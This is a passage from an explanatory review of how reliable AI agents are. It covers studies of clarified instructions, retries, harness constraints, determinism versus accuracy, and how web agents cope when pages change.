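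| Clarified instructions and a plan from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| The same, with a refined plan | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

To clarify each instruction, GPT-5 read the task's scoring script and rewrote the instruction to mention whatever the script checked. With the clarified instructions, GPT-5's average success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, nearly as much as its pass^3 did. The clarification therefore helped mainly by making more tasks solvable, and only slightly by making outcomes steadier.

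An ordinary user has no scoring script to consult. The researchers also had to correct 25 of the 361 rewritten instructions by hand, because 20 had become impossible and five too easy. One of the easy ones contained the address of the forum page the agent was supposed to find.

Some of the gains came from rewriting instructions to work around errors in the test. In one task, the agent had to find five addresses of self-service machines in Shenzhen, but the scoring script accepted only answers with exactly three. The agent failed all three runs with the original instruction and succeeded in all three when the new instruction specified three addresses. This gain is weak evidence of how much users would benefit from describing what they want more carefully.

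Explanations during retries produced the largest gains for Claude and Kimi. A language model, again with access to the test's criteria, played the user and told the agent what was wrong. In one case Claude had turned off screen dimming as instructed, but the script checked a different setting, and the simulated user gave Claude that setting's exact name. A real user would rarely know such a name, though they could explain what they meant by "default font".

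Retries can make the final result more reliable even if the attempts themselves vary. If each attempt independently succeeds half the time, an agent with five retries solves the task in 98% of runs. Three runs in a row would then all succeed 95% of the time, compared with 12.5% without retries. An agent that repeated its first attempt exactly would gain nothing from retrying. Retries also require someone to notice the failure, and an online shopper may not notice that the agent ordered the wrong jacket until it arrives.

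For the plans, a language model was told which runs of the same task had succeeded, compared them with the failed ones, and wrote advice for the next runs. GPT-5 improved in both rounds and Kimi mostly in the first, while Claude did worse after the first and roughly returned to its starting point after the second. The researchers suspect this happened because Claude often solves desktop tasks by writing code, whose effects may not appear in the screenshots used to write the advice.

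The plans may have contributed to Claude's loss by keeping it from reliably solving tasks that it was close to solving every time. They cannot have directly caused failures on tasks it had already solved three times, because those tasks received no plan. Some of those tasks would fail in new runs by chance. Normally, about as many other tasks would become reliable by chance, but fewer did with the plans.

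### Forcing an agent through fixed steps

A harness can also restrict what the agent is allowed to do. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* tested five constraints on tool-calling agents:

- A fixed sequence of states sets the order of the steps.
- Forced tool selection allows only one tool in each state.
- Output validation checks the format of a result before the agent moves on.
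- Bounded retry limits how often the agent can repeat a failed step before the run stops.
- Structured planning rejects the agent's plan until it lists the permitted states and tools in a set format.

One task was to calculate expected losses on 12 loans, and the other was to sort ten contract clauses into categories. Both had four steps in a fixed order. Each combination of task, model and constraints ran 100 times. The table shows the number of runs whose complete record exactly matched the most common one.

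| Task and model | No constraints | First four constraints | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen-2.5-7B | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Contract, Qwen-2.5-7B | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Loans, Gemma-3-27B | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contract, Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 38% | 100% |

Of the first four constraints, one clearly helped, two hurt and one made no clear difference. The agents nearly always used the same tools in the same order and got the same results, with or without the constraints. But the record also included a plan in the model's own words, and "load_document" counted as different from "Load Document". The apparent harm therefore came from differences in the plan's wording, which had no effect on the task.

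Structured planning removed these differences, partly by changing what was recorded. Once the agent's plan passed the check, the harness stored a standard version of it instead of the model's own text. Much of the rise to 100% therefore came from more uniform records rather than more uniform behaviour.

The abstract reports perfect reproducibility for all four combinations, but the detailed results show 98% for the loan task with Qwen. In two of those runs, the model never called the required tool, even after several retries. A harness that forbids every other tool still cannot guarantee that the model will produce a valid call.

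The experiment could show almost nothing about success, because agents already succeeded in 97–100% of runs without the full set of constraints, compared with 98–100% with all five.

The full set of constraints reduced token use by 15–17% compared with no constraints. Qwen also finished 14–25% faster, but Gemma took 41–47% longer. Gemma may have needed more attempts to write an acceptable plan, although the study did not count them.

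These constraints suit tasks whose correct steps are known in advance. A developer could require a shopping agent to search, open a product, choose the options and then add it to the basket. But the developer cannot specify which product to open until the search results appear, and that choice often determines whether the purchase is right.

### Are steadier agents more accurate?

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) compares determinism with accuracy in tool-using agents that make financial decisions. The study covers 4,705 runs at temperature zero, mostly by seven models on three tasks with 50 cases each. In one task, the agent had to escalate, dismiss or investigate alerts about suspicious payments. A case counted as deterministic if every run reached the same decision.

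| Model, on the payment alerts | Same decision in every run | Same tool calls in every run | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 38.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86% | 92% | 34.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 44% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 44% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 40.9% | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68% | 66% | 52.0% |

Qwen was perfectly consistent largely because it chose "investigate" for 76% of the alerts, although that was the right answer for only 20%. A program that dismissed every alert would be just as consistent and would be right 50% of the time, more often than four of these six models. In another experiment, four commercial web agents likewise appeared to leave the same task undone in all 30 runs.

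Across 21 model-task combinations, the correlation between determinism and accuracy was −0.11 (95% confidence interval −0.49 to 0.31). A correlation of 1 would mean that accuracy rises linearly with determinism, −1 that it falls linearly, and 0 that the two have no linear relationship.

The interval is too wide to rule out much. At the lower end, steadier agents would be noticeably less accurate, and determinism would account for about 24% of the variation in accuracy (0.49 squared). At the upper end, steadier agents would be somewhat more accurate, and determinism would account for about 10% of the variation. The data are compatible with a modest relationship in either direction but hard to reconcile with a strong one.

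Khatchadourian describes the result as "no evidence of a relationship", not as evidence that none exists. Detecting a correlation as small as 0.11 would take at least 611 combinations. By the usual approximation, even a true correlation of 0.4 would have less than a 50% chance of showing up clearly in a sample of 21. The sample also contains less information than 21 separate models would, because most models appear two or three times and two of the points come from models that attempted only two cases each.

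An earlier version of the paper reported a correlation of 0.45 between determinism and how well decisions matched the evidence the agent had retrieved. Khatchadourian replaced it after finding that the apparent link came from reconstructed data.

### Why search agents showed a positive link

Mehta's search agents were right more often on questions where their runs followed fewer different paths. This does not contradict Khatchadourian's financial study, because Mehta compared questions answered by the same model, while Khatchadourian compared different models and tasks.

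A model can be more consistent than another on the tasks that are easy for it without being more accurate. Similarly, Banerjee and Raichura found that GPT-4o and an agent using Llama 405B solved about the same share of coding tasks, despite a large gap between their consistency scores.

How often runs agree also depends on the kind of answer the task requires. Two runs that guess at random between three decisions will agree a third of the time, while two that guess a person's name will almost never agree. Agreement on a name is therefore better evidence that both runs found the answer.

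Even within one model, the strength of the link between consistency and success depends on the task. Ma and colleagues used a rank correlation, which is 1 if ranking the tasks by consistency gives the same order as ranking them by success rate. It was 0.80–0.83 in the household simulation and 0.57–0.74 for agents that wrote code to call other programs, but only 0.25–0.40 in WebShop, the simulated shop. There, comparing ten runs predicted success about as well as asking the agent whether it had succeeded (average AUROC of 0.67 and 0.65).

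These correlations do not show that making an agent more consistent will make it succeed more often. An easy task can produce both similar runs and correct answers, and the link for search agents weakened when Mehta adjusted for difficulty. The desktop experiments are better evidence about causation because the researchers changed the agents' randomness themselves. The effect differed from model to model.

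### Using disagreement as a warning

Developers can also use the variation between runs to decide when to trust an agent. Mehta tested a rule that accepts an answer only if three runs agree. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy rose from 74–82% to 87–88%, but the agents answered only 54–62% of the questions. For Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy rose only from 72.2% to 73.4%.

Taking the majority answer from three runs added at most two points for any model. Voting cannot correct a mistake that most runs share, and Mehta attributes the small gain to such repeated errors, in which an early wrong action commits the agent to a wrong path.

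Comparing runs is harder on a shopping site, because three complete runs could place three orders. The agent could stop before payment in each run, and the harness could compare the three baskets and, if they differed, ask the customer what to do. This would triple the cost and would still miss an error that occurred in all three runs.

### When pages change

Constraining an agent makes the most sense when the same task has to run hundreds of times on a stable site. In *Agentic Compilation*, Chundru (2026) proposes calling a language model once to write a complete list of browser actions, which an ordinary program then carries out. Chundru estimates that running a five-step task 500 times would cost $150 in model fees if an agent decided every step, and less than $0.10 with this method.

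The model can still make a different list each time. In tests on live sites, it produced a usable list in 46 of 50 attempts at collecting business records, 47 of 50 at identifying a site's technology and 8 of 10 at filling in forms. The usable lists then gave the right result 95–98% of the time. The advantage is that a person can check the list once, before the program runs it 500 times.

A fixed list cannot handle a page it was not written for. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tests web agents that reuse procedures they have learned. Its 355 tasks run on three self-hosted systems: GitLab, the shop software Magento and the publishing software WordPress. The researchers kept each task the same but changed the site's version or theme, altered its layout and page code, or added pop-ups that blocked clicks. The agents then succeeded less often and took more steps, and more of their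 learned procedures failed. Pop-ups caused the most trouble.

A developer can repair a stored procedure when a button moves, but pop-ups are harder to fix this way because they may appear at a different point in every run. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the learned procedures and changed how the agent used them. At each step, their method lists possible actions (including ordinary clicks and learned procedures), checks which ones the current page allows, and has a language model rank them. They report that this improved results without any relearning.

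Chundru proposes a different compromise, in which the program calls the model only when an element is missing, a pop-up or delay interrupts the sequence, or the extracted data has the wrong format. The model repairs the failed step but does not reorder the others. Stagehand's cache already works in a similar way. Chundru's paper describes the repair method but does not measure how well it works.

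Combining a stored workflow with an agent can succeed more often than using either alone. Suppose a stored workflow always works unless the shop changes in a way that breaks it, which has a 2% chance of happening before each run. An agent that makes its own decisions succeeds 80% of the time, whether or not the shop has changed. By the twelfth run, the workflow has a 78% chance of still working, which is lower than the agent's success rate. If the harness instead calls the agent whenever the workflow breaks, and stores each successful repair, about 99.5% of runs succeed.

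That figure assumes that the harness detects every break, but some changes, such as reordered search results, cause no error. The workflow should therefore also check the result, for example by comparing the item, size and price in the basket with what the customer asked for.

The same check would also work for an agent that chooses its own path. The agent could search again, close a pop-up or open a second jacket's page as needed, but the harness would block payment until the basket was right. The developer would have to specify only the conditions for payment, which are much less likely to change than the shop's layout.
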